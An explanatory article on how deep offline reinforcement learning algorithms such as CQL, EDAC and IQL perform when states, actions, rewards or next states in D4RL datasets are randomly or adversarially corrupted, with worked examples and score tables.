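# How deep offline reinforcement learning algorithms respond to corrupted states, actions, rewards and transitions

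## Offline reinforcement learning and the algorithms compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards to make a sequence of decisions. In its usual online form, the agent acts, observes the result, adjusts its behavior and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch reinforcement learning", the agent learns from a fixed dataset that another controller or a person produced earlier, and it acts in the environment only after training has ended. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where a half-trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients but the treatment histories of past patients already exist.

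An online agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and discover the mistake, but an offline agent learns only from logged data, so errors in the log directly affect what it learns. Such errors arise easily from noisy sensors, human mislabelling or deliberate tampering. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set the central benchmark for the problem in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They corrupted each part of standard datasets in turn and trained the main deep algorithms, which use multi-layer neural networks, on the result.

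### Transitions, returns and values

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, a state is a list of joint positions and speeds, and an action is a list of motor commands. The log records each step as a transition (s, a, r, s'), made up of the state, action, reward and next state. The next state in one transition is also the state in the following one, so a log that stores transitions separately holds two copies of it, and an error can corrupt just one of them.

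A policy π(a|s) assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, the return being the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight.

Two functions describe how good a situation is under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. A simple equation connects them:

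Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected V(s'))

Deep algorithms train a network, the critic, to estimate Q or V. The logged data do not contain the true values, so the algorithms use the equation to compute a substitute. Training moves the critic's estimate for (s, a) toward the value target r + γV(s'), where V(s') is the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. Training on such targets is called temporal-difference learning. It passes both errors and information about distant rewards back to earlier states.

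Suppose an agent passes through states A, B, C and D in order, with γ = 0.9. Leaving A, B or C gives no reward, while leaving D gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The correct values are V(D) = 10, V(C) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, V(B) = 8.1 and V(A) = 7.29. If the critic wrongly estimates V(D) as 20, the target for C becomes 18. As the critic fits each target in turn, the targets for B and A become 16.2 and 14.58. All three values end up twice as large as they should be, even if the logged data for A, B and C are correct. With γ = 0.99, the absolute error would shrink by only 1 percent per step.

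A wrong next state can make the target wrong even when all the critic's values are correct. If the log lists D as the state that follows A, the target for A is 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 7.29.

### Distribution shift

Offline reinforcement learning is difficult even when the log is uncorrupted. To improve on the logged behavior, a policy has to do something the log does not show, so the algorithm must estimate what would have followed. Levine and colleagues call the resulting problem distribution shift, because the networks train on one distribution of states and actions and then have to work on another. The shift comes partly from the new policy visiting different states and partly from its choice of actions. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, uses the target r + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is taken over all possible next actions. If the estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to pick an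 overestimate. Online, the agent tries the action and the reward corrects the estimate. Without that correction, over-optimistic values for unseen actions are inevitable, according to *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

An online algorithm can fail almost completely when trained only on a fixed log. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm, on a log from a half-trained one-legged robot. It scored 0.8 on a scale where online SAC scores 100, while plain imitation of the same log scored 29.0.

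Imitation learning also suffers from distribution shift, and Levine and colleagues restate a known bound on the resulting mistakes. Suppose a policy learns from correct action labels and errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on its number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps erring. If the agent can visit new states and obtain correct labels there, the bound improves to Hε. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring a constant factor, the first bound works out to a mistake at every step and the second to about one mistake per episode. These are worst cases, and real policies often do better.

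Offline algorithms have two standard ways to avoid favoring actions that the data don't support. One is pessimism, which lowers value estimates where data are scarce so that an untried action no longer has the highest estimate. The other is to keep the policy close to the logged behavior. Pessimism can lower the estimates too far, which is still an open problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a new critic with multi-step targets, partly to correct this underestimation.

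### Seven algorithms

Behavior cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train a network to output the logged action a for each state s. It has no critic and imitates good and bad behavior alike, which makes it a useful baseline.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) and MSG rely on pessimistic critics. CQL, from Kumar and colleagues' *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a penalty that pushes down the values of actions outside the data relative to the logged ones, aiming to learn a lower bound on the true values. EDAC, from An and colleagues' *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), trains several critics at once, takes the lowest of their estimates, and adds a term that keeps the critics from becoming alike. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains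 that taking the minimum limits how far overestimated values for unseen state-action pairs can spread. The diversity term is meant to reduce the number of networks, and An and colleagues report needing up to 90 percent fewer than a plain ensemble. MSG, from Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum's *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), also uses an ensemble, but trains the critics independently and lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on their disagreement.

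Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions by training the critic only on actions that occur in the log (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, 2021). The policy then learns by weighted imitation, a form of behavior cloning that gives more weight to actions the critic scores higher. A close relative is sparse Q-learning (SQL), which *AlignIQL* (2024) describes as a reinterpretation of IQL. Sources classify IQL differently. Yang and colleagues place it among the methods that constrain the policy, while *AlignIQL* places it among those that work through the value function. Both descriptions fit, since IQL trains its critic cautiously and its policy by imitation.

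The decision transformer has no critic. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the network design behind large language models, to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return that the user wants. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the method as a form of supervised learning.

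### What each algorithm reads

Corrupting one part of a transition can harm an algorithm only if it uses that part, and the kind of harm depends on how it does so. An algorithm can use the part as an input to a network, as a label that the policy learns to reproduce, or to compute the value target.

| Algorithm | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Input to the policy | Label for the policy | Unused | Unused |
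| CQL, EDAC, MSG | Input to critic and policy | Input to the critic | Part of the value target | Input to policy and critic, to compute the value target |
| IQL, SQL | Input to critic and policy | Input to the critic; label for the policy | Part of the value target | Input to the critic, to compute the value target |
| Decision transformer | Input | Past actions: input. Current action: label | Input, as a sum of later rewards | No separate copy; it is the next s in the sequence |

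The algorithm families differ most in how they handle corrupted actions. CQL, EDAC and MSG follow the generic actor-critic algorithm set out by Levine and colleagues, in which the policy update takes states from the log but samples new actions from the policy itself. The policy is therefore never trained to copy a wrong logged action. The wrong action still misleads the critic, which attributes the reward and next state to an action that did not produce them. In IQL, a wrong action misleads the critic and also becomes a target for the policy to copy.

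BC uses neither rewards nor next states, so corrupting either one leaves its scores unchanged. Yang and colleagues report BC scores of 35.8 on HalfCheetah, 16.0 on Walker2d and 19.5 on Hopper under both reward and next-state corruption. (Many papers call next-state corruption "dynamics corruption" and state corruption "observation corruption".) For the decision transformer, state and next-state corruption are the same, because a trajectory stores each state once. Xu and colleagues store all their data as trajectories, so they can corrupt only states, actions and rewards separately, whereas a log of transitions also has separate next states.

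### The D4RL datasets and the normalized score

Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both take their data from D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. D4RL is still in circulation, and *Minari* (2026), a paper on a public library of such datasets, lists 31 from it. Each D4RL task pairs a log for training with a simulator for testing, because a log alone cannot show how a new policy would perform.

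Most of the corruption results concern three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which have to run or hop forward. Fu and colleagues provide several datasets for each. To make the "medium" data, they trained a policy with SAC, stopped early, and recorded the policy's behavior. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced from the start of training until it reached that level. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data. Yang and colleagues use the later "v2" release of medium-replay for their main results because they consider it closer to data from real settings. Fu and colleagues' scores come from the original release, so they do not serve as a baseline for those results.

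AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze and gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In its "play" and "diverse" logs, the robot often heads for places other than the goal, so a good policy has to join pieces of different trajectories. In Kitchen, a robot arm must bring household objects, such as a microwave and a kettle, into a chosen arrangement. Its logs come from human demonstrations, and the "mixed" version contains no trajectory that completes the whole task. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Its "human" logs contain only 25 demonstrations per task in the 2020 release.

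Returns on these tasks have different scales, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalized score:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On Hopper, for example, BC trained on the medium data earned a return of 923.5 in the 2020 paper, against 3,234.3 for the expert. The published figures imply a random return of about −20, which gives BC a score of 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as CQL's 111.0 on Walker2d medium-expert did in the same paper, and policies worse than random score below 0. On AntMaze the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

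### Poor behavior and false records

Medium-replay logs contain a lot of bad behavior, but they accurately record each state s, action a, reward r and next state s'. An algorithm can therefore learn from them that an action is bad. Suppose the log in the four-state example also contains an unrewarded step from B back to A. Its target is 0.9 × 7.29, or about 6.56, which is less than the 8.1 for going on to C, so the critic ranks the two actions correctly. This is how an algorithm with a critic can do better than the behavior it learned from. On Hopper medium-replay in the 2020 paper, CQL scored 48.6, while BC, which copies good and bad actions alike, scored 11.8.

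Yang and colleagues formally define corrupted data as data in which the reward and next state may come from altered reward and transition functions instead of the environment's true ones, and the pair (s, a) need not be anything that the original controller did. Suppose the log falsely records that the backward step from B ends in D. The target for that step is now 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the critic assigns a higher value to going backward than to going on. Neither answer to distribution shift directly addresses this case, because the false transition is in the log. Pessimism lowers the values of actions that are missing from the log, and a constrained policy stays near the actions that are in it.

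## How researchers corrupt a dataset with random noise or adversarial changes

Yang and colleagues use two numbers to control how much they corrupt a dataset. The corruption rate c is the share of transitions they alter, and the corruption scale ε limits the size of each alteration. Their main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1. They test the trained policies in an unaltered simulator, so the corruption can affect a score only through training.

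The Hopper medium-replay dataset contains 402,000 transitions, according to Xu and colleagues. A corruption rate of 0.3 alters 120,600 of them. Yang and colleagues train on random batches of 256 transitions, so an average batch contains about 77 altered ones, without labels to identify them.

Most experiments alter one element of the selected transitions and leave the other three alone. The rules are as follows:

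| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State s | s + λ · std(s) | The ŝ within ε · std(s) of s that minimizes Q_p(ŝ, a) |
| Action a | a + λ · std(a) | The â within ε · std(a) of a that minimizes Q_p(s, â) |
| Reward r | A uniform draw from [−30ε, 30ε] | −ε · r |
| Next state s' | s' + λ · std(s') | The ŝ' within ε · std(s') of s' that minimizes Q_p(ŝ', π_p(ŝ')) |

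Each component of λ is a separate draw from the uniform distribution on [−ε, ε], and std is the vector of each feature's standard deviation over the whole dataset. Q_p and π_p are a critic and a policy pretrained on the clean data.

### Random corruption

Multiplying the noise by each feature's standard deviation scales it to how much that feature varies, which matters when features have different units. A robot's joint angle may vary by a few tenths of a radian and its speed by several metres per second, so noise of one fixed size would obscure the angle and barely affect the speed.

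At ε = 1, the noise changes each feature by at most one standard deviation, though both papers describe one standard deviation as the scale of the noise. A uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the noise typically amounts to about 0.58 of the feature's standard deviation.

In an invented example, a state has a torso height of 1.2, a joint angle of −0.4 and a speed of 3.0, and these features have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. If the draw is λ = (0.5, −0.8, 0.1), multiplying each value by the matching standard deviation gives noise of (0.1, −0.4, 0.2), and the state in the log becomes (1.3, −0.8, 3.2). The action, reward and next state in that transition are still those recorded for the original state.

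Because the draws are independent, they don't preserve the correlations between real features. A corrupted state can combine a height and a joint angle that never occur together. Yang and colleagues note that state corruption also introduces a distribution shift. The policy is trained partly on altered states but runs only on real ones in the simulator.

For rewards, the rule replaces the original value with one drawn from a fixed range. Yang and colleagues introduced the factor of 30 because they noticed that offline algorithms tend to withstand small random errors in rewards but fail with large ones. They cite a similar finding by Li, Misra and colleagues, whose *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links this resilience to biases in the datasets.

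Errors of this size are large for these tasks. On Hopper, the expert's return of 3,234.3 averages about 3.2 per step if the episode lasts the full 1,000 steps. A random reward can be as large as 30, more than nine times that. ε = 1 is therefore not the same amount of corruption for rewards as for states, so comparing the resulting scores cannot show which element is more fragile in general.

Algorithms can sometimes cope with this corruption, perhaps because it scales the average reward by a constant. The experimenters choose the transitions at random and the new rewards average zero, so the average reward in the log over many similar transitions is 0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. The harm must therefore come from the spread of the errors, which a critic can average out only if the log contains enough similar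 transitions.

Yang and colleagues use less corruption on AntMaze, where they found the algorithms more sensitive to noise. They set c = 0.2, with a scale of 0.3 for states and next states. The action scale stays at 1, and the paper lists the reward scale as 30, apparently meaning the same range as before. AntMaze and Hopper scores therefore reflect different amounts of corruption as well as different tasks.

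### Adversarial corruption

In adversarial corruption, researchers search for harmful changes instead of drawing them at random. Yang and colleagues measure harm by the average estimate of the critics in an EDAC agent trained on the clean dataset. They search by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a point in the direction that lowers a function and pulls it back whenever it leaves a permitted range.

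To corrupt a state s, the researchers start with a vector z whose components lie in [−ε, ε] and update it over 100 steps with a step size of 0.01. At each step, they compute the gradient of the critic's value for s + z · std(s) with respect to z, move z to lower that value, and clip any component that has left the range. They keep the logged action fixed throughout.

For the same invented state, z starts at (0.5, −0.8, 0.1), the numbers from the random draw. Suppose the critic's value rises by 4 per standard deviation of height, falls by 2 per standard deviation of joint angle, and rises by 0.5 per standard deviation of speed. Each step of plain gradient descent then changes z by (−0.04, +0.02, −0.005). The height component reaches its limit of −1 after 38 steps and the angle component reaches its limit of +1 after 90, but the speed component has only reached −0.4 when the search ends. The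 corrupted state is (1.0, 0.1, 2.2).

The critic's value for this state is 6.2 lower than for the true one, whereas the random draw would have raised the value by 3.65. A real critic is not linear, so its slopes change from step to step, but the same principle applies.

At equal ε, adversarial changes can be larger than random noise as well as better aimed, because the search can use more of the permitted range. If every component ends at its limit, the altered state is √3 (about 1.7) times as far from the original as a typical random one, measured in standard deviations.

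To corrupt an action, the search varies the action and keeps the logged state fixed. The transition doesn't include an action for the next state, so the pretrained policy π_p supplies one.

The effect of a low value under the pretrained critic Q_p depends on which element the search corrupts. A worse next state tends to reduce the value target directly. If the search alters the state or the action, the target r + γV(s') stays the same, but the learner uses it for a state-action pair to which Q_p assigns a low value. The learner's own critic may then overestimate the value of a bad action, and an algorithm that imitates the logged actions may copy it.

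The adversarial rule for rewards involves no search. At ε = 1 it reverses the sign, so a reward of 3.2 becomes −3.2 and 0 stays 0. The attack is weaker than its name suggests because the experimenters pick the transitions at random. The average reward in the log is therefore (1 − c − cε)r, which is 0.4r at the main settings. Yang and colleagues also test ε = 2, where it is 0.1r. Both multipliers are positive, so the best policy is still the best on average. An attacker who chose which rewards to reverse could change the ranking, for example by reversing only the rewards for good actions.

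### What the attacker knows

To attack states, actions and next states, the attacker needs the clean dataset, both to train a critic and to compute the standard deviations, and must be able to overwrite individual entries. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the victim will train, because the attack uses this surrogate critic instead of the victim's own.

Yang and colleagues use EDAC as the surrogate, while Xu and colleagues use IQL. Neither group optimizes an attack against the learner it tests. Even when the 2023 comparison tests EDAC, the attack targets a separate EDAC agent trained only on clean data. The attack also cannot adapt to what the learner does, because the alterations are final before the learner starts training. The code that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published for the benchmark saves the altered data and loads them for later training.

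Scores under these attacks are therefore not worst cases. The attacker picks transitions at random, although some must matter more than others, and then lowers the surrogate's value one transition at a time, without considering the trained policy's return. An attack on that return would have to consider the whole training process, which is a much harder optimization problem.

The choice of surrogate might also make the attack stronger against some algorithms than others. Changes that lower the estimates of one EDAC agent may work better against other groups of pessimistic critics than against IQL. Neither paper reports an experiment in which only the surrogate changes. The two sets of adversarial results also differ in the size and storage of their datasets, so the surrogate's effect is hard to isolate.

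### Transition storage and trajectory storage

Yang and colleagues corrupt transitions that are stored separately, while Xu and colleagues corrupt whole trajectories, in which each state is stored only once. Xu and colleagues then split the corrupted trajectories into transitions for the algorithms that need transitions.

Suppose that a log contains the states A, B and C in that order, and an experimenter changes a B into X. The result depends on the storage:

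| Storage and corruption | First transition | Second transition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transitions, state corruption | A → B | X → C |
| Separate transitions, next-state corruption | A → X | B → C |
| Trajectory, state corruption | A → X | X → C |

The same corruption rate therefore affects different shares of the transitions, depending on how the dataset stores states. With separate storage and c = 0.3, state corruption leaves 70 percent of transitions intact. With trajectory storage, a transition is intact only if both of its states are, which has probability 0.7², or 49 percent. About half the transitions used by a temporal-difference algorithm then contain a false state. Behavior cloning uses only s and a, so its affected share stays at 30 percent. Xu and colleagues cite the shared states in explaining why state corruption harms temporal-difference methods so much in their experiments.

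The two false transitions in the last row are consistent with each other. In the earlier four-state example, V(C) is 9, so the transition from X to C trains the critic to assign X a value of 8.1. That is the correct value for B, and it gives A the correct target of 7.29. Under separate next-state corruption, A's target depends on V(X), but the second transition still starts from B and so provides no training target for X. The benefit of consistency is clearest when the critic can learn a separate value for X. A neural network also adjusts its estimates for similar states, so an error at X can spread to correctly recorded states.

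A decision transformer reads several steps at once, so its input is even less likely to be clean. Xu and colleagues use sequences of 20 steps. At c = 0.3, such a sequence contains six altered states on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. However, the transformer can compare each altered state with its neighbors. At every step, the model also receives the sum of the current and all later rewards, so one false reward changes the input for its own step and every earlier one.

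Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out logs without an explicit next state, and they defend independent corruption on several grounds. Altering one element at a time shows how vulnerable each element is. Temporal-difference methods commonly load data into memory as four-part records, and a fault in storage, transmission or memory can damage any part of such a record. So can a hacker. Independent corruption also fits a standard assumption in theoretical work, ε-contamination, which allows arbitrary changes to a share of the records. (In that theory ε is the share, so it corresponds to the corruption rate c here.)

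This defense works for damage that occurs after someone has assembled the records, but not for a faulty sensor, whose single wrong reading appears both as the next state in one transition and as the state in the following transition. Trajectory storage is the better model for that case. Separate corruption can also be detected if the records are still in their original order. Comparing each next state with the state that follows it reveals the mismatches, though not which copy is wrong. The algorithms in the benchmark train on randomly drawn transitions and make no such comparison.

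Independent corruption is still useful for finding which part of an algorithm fails, because it changes one input at a time. Trajectory corruption is more realistic for predicting how an algorithm would handle a log from faulty sensors. Yang and colleagues suggest studying linked states and next states in future research.

The datasets in the two protocols also differ in size. Xu and colleagues mostly train on small datasets, which they corrupt after reducing them. Their 10 percent sample of Hopper medium-replay has 32,921 transitions. Their smallest dataset, for the Kitchen task, has 3,680 transitions in 19 trajectories, so a corruption rate of 0.3 alters 1,104 states and leaves 2,576 unchanged. With so few correct examples, a network has less chance to average out the errors.

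### Mixed corruption and later variants

In mixed corruption, Yang and colleagues select a share c of the transitions and corrupt their states, then make a fresh random selection for the actions, another for the rewards and another for the next states. A single transition can come up in several selections or in none. The total share of damaged transitions is therefore much higher than c:

| Corruption rate per element | Transitions with all four elements intact | Transitions with at least one altered element |
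|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 76% |

If each of a transition's four elements (state, action, reward and next state) is corrupted independently with probability c, the expected share of fully intact transitions is (1 − c)⁴. Yang and colleagues run their mixed experiments at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves about 66 and 41 percent of transitions intact. Xu and colleagues use a rate of 0.3 but corrupt only states, actions and rewards, so all three are intact at about 34 percent of steps. Temporal-difference methods also use the next state, which lowers their figure to about 24 percent.

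Later papers use similar names for different procedures. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) test a change to the optimizer under "mixture" corruption. They build on the benchmark's code and also alter 30 percent of the data, but their mixture covers only states, actions and rewards. Their mixture scores are not directly comparable with the mixed scores in the 2023 paper, which also include next-state corruption. For the adversarial version, they use a pretrained baseline agent as the surrogate but don't name its algorithm.

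*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocol to agents that first learn from a log and then continue to learn online. While online, such an agent trains on recent transitions stored in a replay buffer. The researchers leave the agent's interaction with the environment clean but corrupt the data as it enters the buffer. The agent therefore acts on correct observations and later learns from incorrect records of the same events. It can still gather new experience, but the corrupted records can hide mistakes that this experience would have revealed.

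### False records and noisy behavior

Other papers test algorithms on data that is noisy in a broader sense. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a critic to steer a generative policy, and reports that its performance under "degraded data quality" stays close to its performance on clean data. Comparing such a claim with the corruption results requires knowing whether the noise made the records inaccurate or only made the recorded behavior worse.

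Noise in actions shows the difference. Suppose the controller in the four-state example is at B and commands the robot to go forward to C, but a motor error takes it back to A. If the log contains the action the robot carried out, the transition is (B, back, 0, A). This record is true, and as before it helps the critic rank going back (6.56) below going forward (8.1). Such noise can even help an offline algorithm by making the log cover more actions. The medium-replay logs already contain a lot of it, since SAC chooses its actions partly at random while it learns.

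In Yang and colleagues' protocol, the experimenter adds noise after the data are collected. Suppose the robot went forward from B to C, and the experimenter changes the recorded action to "back". The transition (B, back, 0, C) gives going back a target of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same as for going forward. A critic with no other record of going back gets targets that don't favor the better action, and behavior cloning learns to go back.

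A log may also record the controller's command rather than the movement that followed. The faulty step then becomes (B, forward, 0, A), and going forward receives a target of 6.56. Whether this record is false depends on where the policy will run. On a robot with the same faulty motors, it accurately shows what the command "forward" can lead to, and the policy should take it into account. In a simulator with perfect motors, the command always leads to C. The record then fits Yang and colleagues' formal definition of corrupted data, because its next state comes from a different transition function than the test environment's.

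## How much random corruption of each component costs each algorithm

Yang and colleagues trained six standard algorithms on randomly corrupted medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, at c = 0.3 and ε = 1. They trained each algorithm for 3 million steps with each of four random seeds, then ran each trained policy for 10 episodes in the clean simulator. The table shows averages across the three robots. The four component columns are calculated from the published scores, and the last two columns come directly from the paper.

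| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 45.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |

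IQL has the best average, but EDAC handles corrupted actions better. EDAC's 100.8 on Hopper with corrupted actions is the highest score of any of the six algorithms. With corrupted states or next states, EDAC scores about as badly as a random policy. Its overall average of 23.5 is almost the same as BC's, although the two algorithms behave quite differently.

Corrupted states and next states do the most damage overall. The five algorithms that have a critic average 12.7 under state corruption and 12.3 under next-state corruption, compared with 38.9 under reward corruption and 58.7 under action corruption. MSG and SQL do worst with corrupted states, CQL and IQL with corrupted next states, and EDAC fails equally with both.

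IQL's weakness to next-state corruption depends heavily on one robot, Hopper, where it scores 1.3 with corrupted next states and 52.0 with corrupted states. On HalfCheetah, IQL does better with corrupted next states (36.7) than with corrupted states (21.4). Without Hopper, it would average 27.2 under next-state corruption and 24.3 under state corruption.

SQL is closely related to IQL, but it scores only 3.3 with corrupted states, about a tenth of IQL's score. CQL nearly matches IQL when rewards are corrupted but falls behind it when states, actions or transitions are corrupted.

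Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. IQL's reward score on Hopper, for example, is 69.7 ± 18.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the four seeds, the 4.2-point gap between IQL's action and reward averages has a standard error of about 4.5, so it is too small to rank the two. The 15-point gap between state and next-state corruption has a standard error of about 3. That standard error accounts for the choice of seeds but not the choice of robots, which matters more here.

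The IQL scores also depend on a change to the algorithm. The official version's policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions. Yang and colleagues found that this generally did worse on corrupted data, so they used a policy that outputs a single action. The official version would probably score lower than these results if trained on a corrupted log.

### What the degradation percentages measure

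The degradation percentage compares an algorithm's corrupted scores with its clean ones. Yang and colleagues do not tabulate the clean scores, but BC's are the same as its scores under reward and next-state corruption, which do not affect it.

BC's three clean scores are enough to check the reported 0.4 percent. Six of BC's twelve settings involve corrupted rewards or next states and contribute a loss of exactly zero. The other six are as follows:

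| Robot | Clean score | Corrupted states | Corrupted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 33.4 (7% loss) | 36.2 (1% gain) |
| Walker2d | 16.0 | 9.6 (40% loss) | 18.1 (13% gain) |
| Hopper | 19.5 | 21.5 (10% gain) | 22.8 (17% gain) |

The average loss over these six settings is 0.9 percent, and including the six zeros brings it down to the published 0.4 percent. The published figure is correct, but it combines one large loss with several gains that are probably due to chance, since the clean Walker2d score itself varies by ±7.4.

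BC's scores are also low throughout, so corruption can't lower them by many points. The medium-expert data provide better evidence that BC tolerates noise, because its scores there are much higher. It averages 70.1 on clean data, 70.2 with corrupted states and 67.0 with corrupted actions. But when Yang and colleagues doubled the noise on the medium-replay data for Walker2d and Hopper, corrupting actions lowered BC's average score by about 17 percent relative to clean data.

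The clean scores of the other algorithms can only be estimated. Dividing each average by the share of performance that the algorithm kept gives roughly 75 for EDAC, 63 for IQL and 44 for MSG. By these estimates, random action corruption barely lowers EDAC's score. MSG can lose a smaller percentage than EDAC and still score lower because its estimated clean score is much lower.

These estimates are rough because the paper appears to average the percentage losses of the individual settings, which is not the same as comparing two overall averages. The method fails for CQL. It gives a clean average of about 62 from the random results and about 80 from the adversarial ones, but the two should match because the clean score cannot depend on the attack.

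Comparing each algorithm with BC doesn't require clean scores. An algorithm that scores below BC on corrupted data has gained nothing from its critic. IQL beats BC in 10 of the 12 settings, SQL in 7, CQL in 6, MSG in 5 and EDAC in 4. CQL also takes about six times as long as BC to train on Hopper (22.8 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 3.8).

### Medium-expert and AntMaze data

The order of the components changes with the dataset. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on medium-expert data with the same kinds of noise. The component averages are again arithmetic:

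| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 70.2 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| EDAC | −1.2 | 39.1 | 29.2 | 10.4 | 19.4 |
| MSG | −1.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| CQL | 21.5 | 86.7 | 94.1 | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| SQL | 16.4 | 86.2 | 96.1 | 82.5 | 70.3 |
| IQL | 55.1 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 81.5 |

On the medium-expert data, state corruption becomes the most damaging kind for all five algorithms with a critic. IQL scores 83.5 with corrupted next states, compared with 18.6 on the medium-replay data. One plausible reason is that half of the medium-expert data is expert behavior, so a policy that learns by weighted imitation can do well even when its critic is wrong.

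Plain imitation (BC) is competitive on this dataset. Its average is higher than CQL's and almost the same as SQL's. With corrupted states, BC also beats IQL by 15 points, because IQL does much worse on Walker2d and Hopper. IQL's Hopper score of 23.2 ± 33.6 suggests that some training runs succeeded and others failed.

AntMaze produces a third order. Yang and colleagues tested BC, EDAC, CQL and IQL on four datasets from medium and large mazes, with the lower corruption rate of 0.2 and the smaller state noise described earlier. These are the averages:

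| Algorithm | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EDAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| IQL | 4.8 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 19.4 |

In the maze tasks, IQL performs worst with corrupted states and rewards, even though the state noise is less than a third of its usual size. The false rewards range from -30 to 30, while the true reward for reaching the goal is 1. In the large mazes, IQL never reaches the goal with corrupted states and reaches it in about 1 percent of attempts with corrupted rewards.

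Next-state corruption is the least harmful kind for CQL on AntMaze, although it was the most harmful on medium-replay. The AntMaze result is uncertain because CQL's score on one of the medium mazes is 37.5 ± 28.6.

BC ignores rewards and next states, so it would also score zero on these mazes with clean data. Its zeros therefore do not show that corruption lowered its score. EDAC's zeros are also ambiguous, because there is no clean EDAC score to compare them with.

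Houssaini and colleagues list an average of 57 for IQL on clean data over six AntMaze datasets, two more than in the corruption test. IQL's 49.0 under action corruption is not far below that, so corrupting actions probably lowers its score only a little here. The comparison is loose because the sets of mazes and the training setups differ.

### Why the ranking depends on the chosen scales

Which component looks most damaging to corrupt depends partly on how much noise the experimenters chose to add. State noise of one standard deviation and a random reward between −30 and 30 have no common unit. Reward corruption would have looked almost harmless with a narrower reward range, and might have looked the most damaging with a wider one.

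Noise in states and noise in actions are also hard to compare, even though the experimenters scale both by standard deviations, because a state usually has more features than an action. In one maze task that Houssaini and colleagues use, a state has 29 numbers and an action has 8, so equal noise per feature moves the whole state about 1.9 times as far as the whole action, measured in standard deviations.

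For CQL, corrupted states do more damage than corrupted actions at ε = 1, but the order reverses at ε = 2. At ε = 1, its average score on Walker2d and Hopper is 31.1 with corrupted states and 66.3 with corrupted actions. At ε = 2, the averages fall to 20.9 and 17.3, respectively.

States and next states can be compared more fairly because they contain the same features with nearly the same standard deviations. The same ε therefore adds nearly the same amount of noise to each, so the choice of units cannot explain why IQL does worse with corrupted next states on medium-replay data but worse with corrupted states on medium-expert data. That difference must come from the data and from how the algorithm uses each component.

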